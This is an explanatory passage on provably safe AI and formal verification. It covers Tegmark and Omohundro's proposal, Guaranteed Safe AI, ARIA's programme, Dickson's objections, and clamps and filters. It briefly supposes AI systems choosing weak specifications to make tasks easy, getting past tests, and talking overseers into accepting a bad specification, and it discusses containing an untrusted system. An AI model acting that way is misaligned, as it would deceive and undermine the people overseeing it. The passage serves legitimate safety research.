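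An AI system that writes its own specification could also make the task easy by choosing a weak one. Chaudhuri and colleagues guard against this by having people guide the agent that writes specifications. The agents that search for proofs must prove the approved version.

### Proposals for provably safe AI

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They reasoned that a system much cleverer than its testers might get past any test, but even it could not do something mathematically impossible. They proposed having powerful AI systems write software together with proofs that people could check using simple programs they trust. They also proposed hardware that would run only programs with a suitable proof. Melo and colleagues say their own argument supports this plan because it also favours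 building guarantees into a system from the start.

Most current AI systems are trained, so they lack the structure that makes proofs easy. A filter avoids this problem for properties that anyone can judge from the output, but it doesn't help with properties such as "gives honest advice". Tegmark and Omohundro hoped that AI tools could extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which people could verify and use in place of the network. In 2024 Eric Michaud, Tegmark and others tried to do this automatically for small networks trained on 62 simple algorithmic tasks, such as adding binary numbers, and succeeded on 32. Nobody has done anything similar for a whole language model.

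*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, including Tegmark and Omohundro, makes explicit that a safety proof depends on assumptions. It proposes three components: a world model that describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof anyone can check. The guarantee may be a probability, for example that the risk of a bad outcome is below one in a million according to the world model. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency then put £59 million into developing the approach through Safeguarded AI, a programme directed by Dalrymple.

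Andrew Dickson set out the main objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argued that proofs are about symbols, whereas the threats that worry people most are physical. A proof that a DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would need a far more detailed model of the human body than any that exists. Dickson therefore doubted that strong guarantees against such threats would be available soon.

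The proofs of 2026 bear on only part of this disagreement, because they are good evidence just for the prediction that AI would make proofs easy to produce. A processor comes with a manual that describes exactly what each instruction should do, and cryptographers have spent decades working out what a secure messaging protocol has to guarantee, but no comparable description exists for a human body or an economy. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan therefore looks much more promising for building servers that nobody can hack than for preventing every way an AI system could contribute to a pandemic.

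Critics also object to CSER's point that engineers need to prove only their own program safe. They reply that even one program has to be safe in every possible environment, which brings back all the difficulty. This is partly right. Covering every environment is no trouble for properties of the output alone, and the clamp's proof does so. But no system can be proved harmless in every possible environment, because any system, even one that does nothing, does harm in some of them. In one possible environment, somebody has wired a bomb to go off when the heater turns on, and in another, the bomb goes off unless the heater turns on.

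Every useful claim about harm must therefore leave out some environments. Whether those environments ever occur is an empirical question that neither Rice's theorem nor Gödel's helps to answer. A designer can reduce the risk by monitoring the assumptions. For example, a second thermometer could cut the power as soon as the water heats faster than the model allows, which would catch the leak. Monitoring works only if the problem shows up in time and there is a safe fallback. CSER concedes that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice even when they are predictable in principle, and calls this a great potential source of risk.

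### Whether highly capable systems fit

Designers can make a weak enough property provable for any system by adding a clamp, a simple component that restricts the system's output to an allowed set. The system then loses any useful behaviour that the clamp rules out. A water heater loses almost nothing useful when its temperature is limited to 90 degrees. Limiting an AI adviser to ten fixed answers would make it easy to verify but would remove nearly everything people want from it.

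Gumbau Mezquita describes a general tension between safety and generality. Some tension clearly exists, but no theorem establishes how large it has to be. If a program can judge exactly which outputs are acceptable, a filter that uses it blocks only unacceptable ones, and no useful behaviour is lost. If the program has to be cautious, the loss depends on how often it rejects harmless outputs. Nobody has measured that loss for a system that does open-ended work, such as running a company, under a specification strong enough to rule out the harms people fear.

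A highly capable AI system may not need a proof itself if the things it makes have one. People can rely on Claude's proofs about the libraries because Rocq checked them, even though nobody has proved anything comparable about Claude. Similarly, an untrusted AI system could design a controller for a power grid and prove that the controller never overloads a line, and the grid's operators would run only the controller. They would still have to contain the AI system while it worked and make sure it didn't talk them into accepting a bad specification. This approach also requires tasks for which people can write down what counts as success. It suits power grids much better than giving advice or negotiating a treaty, and nobody knows how much of the work people will want from advanced AI meets this requirement.
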